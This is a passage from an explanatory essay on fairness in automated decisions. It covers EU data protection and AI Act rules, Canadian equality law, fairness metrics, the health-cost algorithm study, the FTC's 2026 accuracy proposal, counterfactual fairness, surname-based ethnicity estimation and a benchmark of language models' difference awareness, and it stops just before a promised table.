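The French decision also shows how uncertain the line between direct and indirect discrimination is. The watchdog called the discrimination indirect, yet a translation quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* has it writing that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", which sounds like direct discrimination. The label matters because Meta could try to justify indirect discrimination, for instance by arguing that its system shows people adverts that interest them.

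### Fairness in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to process information about identifiable people "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner" (Article 5(1)(a)). It doesn't define "fairly", but the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national privacy regulators, interprets the word as ruling out processing that is unjustifiably harmful, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. A lender that secretly used the location of applicants' phones to score them could breach this principle even if it treated every ethnic group alike.

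Fairness in this sense can also include non-discrimination. Weerts and colleagues explain that the Dutch Data Protection Authority relied on it in the childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration needed to know whether applicants lived lawfully in the Netherlands, but it treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk. Checking their residence status would have disadvantaged fewer people.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human review, express their view and contest the decision.

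In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant could be left without protection, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency was not responsible for the refusal.

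Under *SCHUFA*, a company that only makes the prediction can be legally responsible for the decision too. If the lender in the running example bought its score from an agency, the agency would fall under Article 22, because the lender follows the score in every case.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used their data to reach the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could meet this requirement, but providing a complicated formula would not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

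Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant that two more years in the same job would have put her in the high band. This explanation serves procedural fairness, but she can't learn from it how the approval rates of groups A and B compare. She would need different evidence to bring a discrimination claim.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties before anyone has complained. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Its strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring.

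Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A lender whose repayment records cover only people it approved would have to consider what those records leave out.

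The AI Act refers to discrimination that other EU laws prohibit and doesn't define bias by a metric. A provider who wants to know how large a gap between groups is acceptable therefore has to look to the contextual test under the equality directives.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The lender would have to describe how it will use the score, which groups the score may affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it and how applicants can complain. The lender would also have to notify the authority that supervises compliance with the Act. The assessment could reveal the gap between groups A and B, but Article 27 sets no target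 for approval rates.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed these duties because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists credit scoring and recruitment among the uses whose duties were postponed to December 2027.

| Duty or power | Applies from |
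|---|---|
| Equality directives and GDPR | Already in force |
| Permission to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions | 27 July 2026 |
| Data and bias duties for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights assessment by the deployers in Article 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Data and bias duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
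| Full compliance for older high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

If a private lender's credit-scoring system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. An old, biased system could therefore be exempt from duties that a new and better one must meet. Equality law and the GDPR would still apply to both.

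Under the amendments, a deployer may also reuse parts of the impact assessment that the GDPR already requires, and the EU's AI Office must provide a template questionnaire. This saves paperwork, although a privacy assessment may contain little about discrimination. Equality bodies can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the AI Act, which must request it from the company where necessary. They also keep any power they already have to ask companies directly. This access could help a body like the Dutch Institute investigate a system without inferring how it works from the outside.

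### Canada and substantive equality

In *Andrews* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada adopted substantive equality, which concerns people's actual position and the effects of a rule on them. It rejected the idea that the constitution only requires the government to treat people in similar situations alike. Courts now ask whether a law, openly or through its effects, creates a distinction based on a protected or similar characteristic, and whether it reinforces or worsens a group's disadvantage. Unlike claimants under the American constitution, Canadian claimants do not have to prove intent to discriminate.

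*Fraser* (2020) concerned federal police officers, most of them women with young children, who had shared jobs. They could not buy back the pension credits they lost by working fewer hours, although officers on unpaid leave could. The government argued that the women had chosen to work less. The Court ruled for the women because their choice reflected an unequal division of childcare and the pension rules added to that disadvantage.

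Canada also stopped distinguishing sharply between direct and indirect discrimination under its human rights statutes, which cover private employers and lenders. In *Meiorin* (1999), a woman had fought forest fires competently for three years before she failed a new running test, which most men passed and most women failed. The Court applied one test to both kinds of discrimination. An employer must show that its standard is reasonably necessary and that accommodating the people it excludes would cause undue hardship. Under that test, the lender might have to consider other evidence of reliability for members of group B, even at some cost to itself.

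The Supreme Court has since limited the constitutional doctrine. In *Sharma* (2022), a narrow majority held that claimants must show the challenged law created or contributed to a disproportionate impact, and that the state has no general duty to remedy social inequality. A government lender could therefore argue that group B was already disadvantaged before the lender set its cut-off, while group B could reply that each refusal makes the disadvantage worse.

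## Should a system reproduce existing differences between groups?

A government lender that blames group B's disadvantage on events that happened before it set its cut-off takes a side in a wider dispute. In the running example, 56% of group A and 32% of group B would repay a loan. Some people see this difference as a fact about borrowers that an accurate score should reflect, while others see it as a result of injustice that a fair lender should correct instead of passing on. The two sides may disagree about whether the figures are right, or only about what the lender should do with them.

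### Two assumptions about the data

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces much of the dispute to assumptions that designers rarely state. Decision-makers can't observe qualities such as a student's ability or a borrower's reliability, so they rely on records such as test scores or earlier debts. Designers have to make assumptions about how well these records match the qualities, because nobody can check this directly.

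Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about how data relate to the quality a system is trying to measure. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that people who look alike in the data are alike in that quality. The second, "we're all equal", is that the quality has about the same distribution in every group, so any large gap between groups in the data must come from how the data were produced. For example, if wealthy families pay for coaching before an entrance test, their children will score higher than equally able classmates.

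Each assumption supports a different kind of fairness. If the data describe people accurately, a system can meet the requirement of individual fairness, that similar people be treated similarly, by treating similar records similarly. If the groups are equal and the records are distorted, that method carries the distortion into the decisions, and it would be fairer to select the same share of each group. The lender should therefore keep lending to everyone in the high band under the first assumption, but divide its 800 loans equally between the groups under the second.

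"We're all equal" can be a factual claim or a moral stance, and repayment records could disprove only the factual claim. The factual claim implies that the lender's score is wrong. For group B to match group A's 560 repayers, 400 of the 800 people in its low band would have to repay, which is 50% instead of 20%. The moral stance is that although fewer members of group B would repay, the lender shouldn't count this against them, perhaps because banks turned their parents away.

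The data may also exaggerate a real difference. If 30% of group B's low band would repay, the group's base rate would be 40%, which is higher than the score implies but still well below group A's.

### Metrics that preserve a difference

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell sort fairness metrics by how they treat existing differences between groups. They call a metric bias-preserving if a system that predicted every outcome in the data perfectly would always satisfy it. Equalised odds and predictive parity are bias-preserving because a lender that made no errors would satisfy both. When base rates differ between groups, that lender would fail demographic parity, which Wachter and colleagues call bias-transforming because a lender can satisfy it only by departing from the existing pattern.

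Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell classified twenty fairness metrics and found that most are bias-preserving. They argue that EU equality law aims to change people's actual position, so an organisation that uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions about people may have to justify the inequality that the metric preserves.

Critics of demographic parity, by contrast, see it as a flaw in the metric that a perfect predictor can fail it. Which side is more persuasive depends on where the outcomes in the data came from. For COMPAS, the recorded outcome is arrest. If police wrongly arrest a man whom the tool rated high risk, equalised odds counts the prediction as correct, so a tool could have equal error rates and still repeat the mistakes of the police. But older patients do have more heart attacks than younger ones, and a hospital that predicted equal rates for both groups would endanger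 the older patients. The name "bias-preserving" is misleading in the hospital's case, because equalised odds would preserve a real medical difference.

### When a label measures something else

Data can also accurately record something other than what a system is meant to predict. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, such as creditworthiness or teacher quality, and the measure that stands in for it. A model learns to predict its label, the outcome recorded in its training data. If the label is a poor measure of the construct, making the model better at predicting the label may not make it better at predicting the construct.

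Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing a measure's validity before arguing about the fairness of the predictions. These tests check whether the measure covers every important part of the construct, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and what happens when people start to use it. Suppose the lender labels anyone who misses three payments as a defaulter. This label doesn't distinguish a borrower who spent those months in hospital from one who had the money and chose not to pay. The lender could compare the label with rent records, or with what borrowers eventually repaid. If members of group B more often miss payments and catch up later, the label exaggerates the difference between the groups.

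### The health-cost algorithm

The best-known example of a bad label comes from a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

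The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people need costlier care. By that standard it worked well, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of about 26%. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, and the algorithm used spending as a measure of need. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that some Black patients trust doctors less or receive less care from them.

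The researchers simulated a programme that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital can't know in advance, so the researchers also trained new models on the same information to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

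The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This correction required people to agree that the programme was for patients who are ill. An insurer that only wanted to find next year's most expensive customers could have called the original label valid. The correction didn't require anyone to assume that Black and white patients are equally healthy, or to add points for race. The number of illnesses is also an imperfect label, because a patient with five stable conditions may gain less from a nurse's visits than one with a single worsening condition.

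### Splitting the lender's loans equally

The lender's problem could be a bad label, a score that underestimates group B, or a real difference in repayment. Suppose the lender makes 400 loans to each group in all three cases. It moves 200 loans from group A's high band, where 160 of the borrowers would have repaid, to group B's low band. The table shows how the result depends on the low band's true repayment rate.

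| Share of group B's low band who would repay | Group B's base rate | Defaults among the 200 added borrowers | All defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as the score implies | 32% | 160 | 280 |
| 50% | 56%, the same as group A's | 100 | 220 |
| 60% | 64% | 80 | 200 |

If the score is right, total defaults rise from 160 to 280, and 160 of the 200 people the policy was meant to help default. If the score underrates the low band and 60% of its members would repay, only 80 of them default. Group B as a whole would then be more reliable than group A, and a lender that earns as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default would lend to the entire low band for profit alone. The equal split would still cause 40 more defaults than the original policy, because the people who lose loans are more likely to repay than those who gain them.

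*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how lending under a fairness rule later affects borrowers. In the model, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Requiring either demographic parity or equal true positive rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Either rule can cause harm where a lender that only maximised profit would not, because a lender trying to meet the rule may lend to people who are likely to default.

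In simulations with American credit scores, Liu and colleagues assumed that a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150. The 200 added borrowers in group B would then lose an average of 105 points if 20% repaid and 15 points if 60% repaid. They would gain on average only if more than two thirds repaid. Liu and colleagues also showed that lending more to a group is more likely to help it when the score underestimates its members, which fits the smaller loss at 60%.

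The model leaves out what borrowers do with the money. Someone who bought a van, worked for a year and then defaulted may still be better off than if the lender had refused her. The model also covers only one round of lending, so it can't show whether the loans would improve group B's incomes over a generation.

### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

This dispute entered American consumer law in July 2026, when the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed treating some corrections of AI output as deception. Federal law forbids companies to mislead reasonable consumers about things that matter to their decisions. The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output possible. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*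 (2026) reports that the FTC also cites a figure of over 90% for users who do no further fact-checking.

According to the FTC, a company may deceive its users if it steers a system towards a goal it has not disclosed to them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) quotes the commission's example of a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary mistakes, or hallucinations, do not count as steering because they result from the limits of the technology. A company can also avoid liability by telling users about such goals, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

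The FTC's main example of a law that encourages steering is Colorado's. It fears that developers would distort accurate outputs to avoid disparate-impact suits. It acknowledges that Colorado has "materially revised" the law but thinks the new version raises many of the same concerns, because a developer might still be liable for a customer's discrimination. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that the law "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output. It argues that complying with a state law is no defence to deception, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires deception. This argument is weaker against the revised statute, because the notice, explanation and human review it requires do not make a prediction less accurate.

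The lender example illustrates the FTC's strongest case. Suppose a vendor sells the lender a score as an estimate of repayment, but secretly raises the scores of 200 people in group B's low band so that each seems to have an 80% chance of repaying. The lender expects 40 defaults among them and gets 160. The vendor has misled its customer, even if its motive was good. Nobody would be misled if the vendor supplied an honest score and the lender openly chose to lend equally to both groups. Kuppler and colleagues' proposal of keeping predictions accurate and making corrections in the decision rule would therefore avoid the FTC's complaint.

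The health algorithm is a harder case for the commission because its new label shifted scores in favour of Black patients, which might look like steering, but also helped hospitals identify more accurately who was ill. Whether a correction reduces accuracy depends on what the user wanted the system to predict.

### Objections to the proposal

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing for a coalition of about 20 attorneys general, argues that a model has no neutral output to distort. Developers choose the training data and shape the model's behaviour after training, and they already block instructions for making weapons of mass destruction. The attorneys general think most consumers expect a product to obey the law, including the law against discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination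 Laws* rejects the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.

The attorneys general go too far when they write that none of these adjustments reduces accuracy. When Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised false positive rates by blurring the scores of Black defendants, the scores became little better than guesses. A correction can also improve accuracy, as with the health algorithm. An agency or court would have to examine each correction to know its effect on accuracy.

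The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) distinguishes speech from conduct. What a developer allows a chatbot to write is mostly speech, which the Constitution protects from government attempts to balance opinion. Hiring and lending are conduct, which states may regulate, so a law against discrimination doesn't force anyone to say something false. This argument works for the lender's decisions, because approving a low-band applicant is not a claim that she will repay. It doesn't work for the vendor that secretly added points, because selling a score as an estimate of repayment is such a claim.

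Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), argue that "accuracy" has a clear meaning only for some systems. A disease diagnosis can be right or wrong, but it is less clear what would make a ranking of job applicants accurate, and they think the word makes no sense for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. They compare the FTC's proposal to a federal agency ordering newspapers to print a disclaimer whenever it thinks their politics have displaced the truth. They also object that the FTC names "so-called 'equity'" as a goal that might displace accuracy, which they see as penalising one side of a political argument. The groups warn that a future commission could use the same power over model outputs about climate science or vaccines. The libertarian Cato Institute also objects to the FTC acting as an arbiter of truth.

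Other objections concern the FTC's power over state law. The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides a state's. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) adds that a company that ignores state AI law is more likely to be deceiving consumers than one that obeys it. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, supports the exception for hallucinations but argues that the proposal contradicts itself, because if a company can avoid deception by disclosing its goals, it can obey Colorado's law, say so, and still comply with federal law. Arnold & Porter suggest that state law could still be an obstacle to federal policy if it pushed developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully.

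The commission voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law, and courts have not yet tested its argument about state law. Colorado is preparing to apply its revised statute from January 2027. At an October hearing on the draft rules, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another year (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

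### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts that could be checked. The lender could lend to 100 people chosen at random from group B's low band. If the score is right, about 20 will repay, and if the true rate is 60%, about 60 will. Chance is very unlikely to make one result look like the other. The lender might face 80 defaults, and it would have to offer its ordinary terms, since a very high interest rate could itself cause defaults.

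Researchers could also test the FTC's premise about what users expect. They could ask employers who buy hiring software whether they assume the vendor has adjusted it to comply with discrimination law, and whether learning that it had would change their decision to buy. The ACLU complains that the commission offers no evidence about what buyers assume. But a survey could not establish what users are entitled to expect, and most buyers may never have thought about the question.

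If the lender's trial confirms that only 20% of the low band would repay, better labels and more accurate scores would do little to close the gap, and the equal split would still mean 120 more defaults. Someone who blames group B's low repayment rate on decades of exclusion might accept those defaults. Someone else might agree about the history but object that the 200 people in group A who lose their loans excluded nobody, and that taxpayers should pay for the remedy instead. They could not settle this disagreement with more repayment data.

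## May a fair system take group membership into account?

A lender that decides to make up for past exclusion must first find out, or guess, who belongs to group B. Many people think a fair lender should never use that information, whatever its motive. Others think a lender that ignores ethnicity may help keep group B where past exclusion left it. American lawyers call the first view anti-classification, because it forbids treating people differently according to traits such as race or sex. They call the second anti-subordination, because it forbids practices that keep a group in an inferior position.

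### Classification and subordination

The Office of Legal Counsel traces the colour-blind view to the Fourteenth Amendment, which guaranteed everyone the equal protection of the laws after the Civil War. James Garfield, then a congressman, said it would cover every citizen "without regard to color". On this view, race has no bearing on what a person deserves, so a decision that depends on it wrongs the individual, regardless of how well the group is doing. The FTC quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote in 2006, "It is a sordid business, this divvying us up by race."

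The rule also protects everyone by the same standard, and no judge has to decide which groups count as disadvantaged or when society has made up for past wrongs against them. It avoids a common injustice of group remedies as well. If the lender moves a loan from an applicant in group A to one in group B, the first applicant may be poorer than the second.

Owen Fiss's "Groups and the Equal Protection Clause" (1976) is the classic statement of the opposing view. Fiss objected that a ban on classification would allow a neutral test that shuts out a disadvantaged group, yet forbid a college from reserving places for Black students as well as from excluding them. He proposed that the state may not worsen or prolong the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group, meaning a recognisable social group that has long been at the bottom of society and has little political power.

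Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that people who ignore past discrimination find it easier to blame a present gap on innate differences between groups.

Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel argued in "The American Civil Rights Tradition" (2003) that the rule against classification cannot be applied on its own, because someone must decide what counts as classifying. Police openly use race when they search for a suspect of a particular race, but American courts have generally not treated this as a racial classification. Balkin and Siegel thought that judges decide what counts partly by asking whether a practice degrades a group, and that a concern about subordination therefore shapes the rule against classification.

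Both sides can claim the history of the Fourteenth Amendment. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes Senator Jacob Howard, who said in 1866 that the Amendment would abolish laws that subject "one caste of persons to a code not applicable to another". Defenders of colour-blindness emphasise his objection to a separate code, while followers of Fiss emphasise his reference to caste.

### What remains after a company deletes ethnicity

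The easiest way to avoid classifying people is to delete the protected characteristic from the data. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a car insurer to show how this can produce unfair results. In the example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else.

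Suppose each aggressive driver costs the insurer £1,000 a year and other drivers cost nothing (these numbers are illustrative).

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 100 | 100 |
| Aggressive drivers | 20 | 20 |
| Red cars | 20 | 60 |
| Red cars with aggressive drivers | 12 | 16 |
| Other cars | 80 | 40 |
| Other cars with aggressive drivers | 8 | 4 |

An insurer that knows only the colour of each car would charge £350 for a red one, because 28 of the 80 red cars have aggressive drivers. It would charge £100 for any other car. Members of group C would pay £150 on average and members of group D £250, although both groups cost the insurer £200 per driver. Colour acts as a proxy for group membership, because three quarters of the red cars belong to group D.

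If the insurer also knew each driver's ethnicity, it would charge £600 for a red car in group C and about £267 for one in group D. Both groups would then pay £200 on average. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear model, including race in this way removes the unfairness that leaving it out created. But a careful driver of a red car in group C would pay more than twice as much as one in group D, explicitly because of their ethnicity. The colour-blind rule forbids this, and European law would treat it as direct discrimination.

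### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose another test. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Let G be the person's group, X her record and D the decision. U stands for background factors that nothing else in the model causes. The condition is that

P(D_{G←g}(U) = d | X = x, G = g) = P(D_{G←g′}(U) = d | X = x, G = g)

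for every decision d and every other group g′. The arrow means that the analyst sets the person's group to a chosen value and recalculates everything that group membership affects.

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to Mara, a member of group B who has held her job for one year. The analyst's causal model assumes that employers' prejudice shortens the job tenure of group B members by two years. The analyst first uses Mara's record to infer background factors such as her reliability, then sets her group to A and recalculates her record, which now has three years of tenure. If the lender would approve a loan on that record, its refusal was not counterfactually fair.

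A looser version of the test changes the person's group and keeps every other attribute the same, as in the loan example in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025). The lender passes this version automatically because its score does not use ethnicity.

Under the stricter version, even a perfect prediction of repayment can be unfair. If people lose their jobs because of prejudice and default because they lost their jobs, ethnicity is one cause of default. Kusner and colleagues would base the loan decision on factors that ethnicity does not cause, such as qualifications the applicant would have had in either group.

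Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness is a complicated way to require equal approval rates across groups. If background factors have the same distribution in both groups, and everyone would get the same decision in either group, the approval rates must be equal. The lender's rates of 60% and 20% would therefore fail the counterfactual test. Rosenblatt also argues that any system with demographic parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, disputed the equivalence in 2024. The change Rosenblatt calls trivial can matter a great deal to individuals, because a lender with equal approval rates might choose carefully in group A and at random in group B.

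### Can ethnicity or sex change on its own?

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an analyst must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. In one, Mara is born to parents in group A. In another, only her name is different, and it makes loan officers think she belongs to group A. Her job history would probably differ only in the first case.

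*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a deeper objection to causal models, which concerns their assumption of modularity, the idea that an analyst can change one causal link and leave the others intact. A model of the Berkeley admissions figures, for example, might have one arrow from sex to admission and another that runs through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect of sex, the analyst imagines that everyone applies to the mathematics department, then changes the sex on each form and compares the results.

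Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this treats sex as a bodily trait that exists by itself and then produces social effects. In their view, the expectation that mathematics suits men is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. They compare sex with religion. Going to Mass and accepting the pope's authority help to make Catholicism what it is, rather than being effects of it. One Catholic can stop going to Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

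If insecure work is part of belonging to group B, an analyst who gives Mara a secure career changes part of her ethnicity, not only its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would first identify the practices and beliefs that make up a group, then debate which decisions wrongly act on them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is stronger against tests that imagine how a person's life would have gone with a different race or sex than against small experiments. A researcher can send a lender two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the lender should have to explain any difference in its answers. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can vary what a decision-maker sees, but deny that this isolates the effect of race or sex. Their own approach would not give a court a number, although the number from a counterfactual test is only as reliable as the causal model behind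 it.

### Four uses of group data

People who argue about whether a lender may "use ethnicity" often have different uses in mind. The law treats some of these uses much more strictly than others.

| Use | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing: compare the groups' results | Generally lawful, but most lenders may not ask applicants about race | Lawful where strictly necessary to find bias, with safeguards |
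| Choosing a model: prefer the equally accurate score with the smaller gap | Title VII can require it of employers, but the Justice Department objects to the motive | The proportionality test can require it |
| Adjusting scores: add points for group B | Title VII bans it for employment tests; in lending it is ordinarily disparate treatment | Direct discrimination, unless it counts as lawful positive action |
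| Different thresholds: set a lower cut-off for group B | The same | The same |

An audit affects nobody's loan, but it needs data that lenders often lack. American investigators commonly fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two clues:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. She lives in a district where 1% of all group B members and 4% of all group A members live. Multiplying the surname and district shares gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for group B and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 for group A, so BISG estimates a 27% chance that she belongs to group B, which is 0.006 divided by the sum of the two products. If the district shares were swapped, the estimate would be 86%.

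The FTC objects that investigators who use BISG infer discrimination from a disparity that they have also inferred. How serious this problem is depends on which people BISG mislabels. If it mislabelled a random fifth of each group, the lender's approval rates would appear to be 52% and 28%, a gap of 24 percentage points instead of the real 40. But successful members of group B may be more likely to live in group A's districts. If BISG mistook 100 of group B's 200 borrowers for members of group A and made no other errors, the rates would appear to be 64% and 11%, and the gap would appear to widen to 53 points. Refusing to estimate ethnicity avoids these errors, but then nobody can measure the gap.

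In the EU, the GDPR generally forbids organisations to process especially sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion and health. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. They could use it only if other data, such as anonymised records, would not be good enough, and they had to delete it afterwards. This exception is now in *Article 4a* of the amended Act and still applies only where processing is "strictly necessary". According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep that limit.

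The amended EU AI Act extends the permission to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk. A lender that buys credit scores from another company may therefore check them for ethnic bias under the same safeguards. The extension does not require anyone to check.

Choosing between models raises the question of motive. If the lender switched to the score that counts savings-club contributions, 100 loans would move from group A to group B. The lender would use ethnicity to compare the two scores, but not to score any applicant.

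The Office of Legal Counsel, however, holds that even a neutral choice is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, the 100 members of group A who would lose their loans could complain. Among other authorities, the office cites Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's decision not to review a Virginia school's admissions policy. But the office also lets complainants rely on a less harmful alternative, which an employer can hardly consider without looking at its racial effects. In *Ricci*, the Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone.

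American law is clearer about adjusting scores. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service encouraged state job centres to report aptitude scores as percentiles within each racial group, so two people with the same number of correct answers could get different results. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended this practice, known as race-norming, by forbidding employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so employers may look for a better test but may not rescale the results of their existing one by group.

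The ban prevents employers from using several technical remedies, including the method that equalises both error rates by treating each group's applicants differently. It has no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy, so if a test underestimated one group, an employer could look for better questions but could not add points for everyone in that group. American law is less strict in other fields. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to take sex into account because this made its predictions more accurate.

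Adding ten points to group B's scores has the same effect on who gets a loan as lowering the group's cut-off by ten points, but only the second method leaves the scores unchanged as estimates of repayment.

EU law allows some positive action to offset a group's disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has kept the scope for it narrow. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. A lender that lowered group B's cut-off on its own initiative would probably discriminate directly against group A.

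### When language models should notice a difference

A similar dispute arises over chatbots. Wang and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and that Anthropic's Claude said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. They blame a habit of treating every distinction between groups as bias. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats groups alike.

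Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. Four sets concern facts, including American law. In one question, a shop bans headwear, and the correct answer is that it might refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but not a hijab, because employers must make reasonable allowance for religion. The other four concern values, with questions such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

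They use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of those correct answers and the cases where the model draws a distinction it should not. If a model is right on 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly draws one on 200 of the others, it scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness.

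In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers used four different prompts to tell three of the larger models to avoid bias, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation might now say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where they should not.

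The questions about values do not have neutral answers. One set covers whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into particular jobs, and counts "Black Americans" as correct where they are under-represented. Someone who believes in colour-blindness would reject that answer on principle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute such values and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose. A low score on the hijab question is better evidence of a fault, because it means the model got the law wrong.

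Newer models can still lose the ability to draw distinctions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and two Chinese models on the four sets about values. The table shows the models' difference awareness before and after they were asked to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes.

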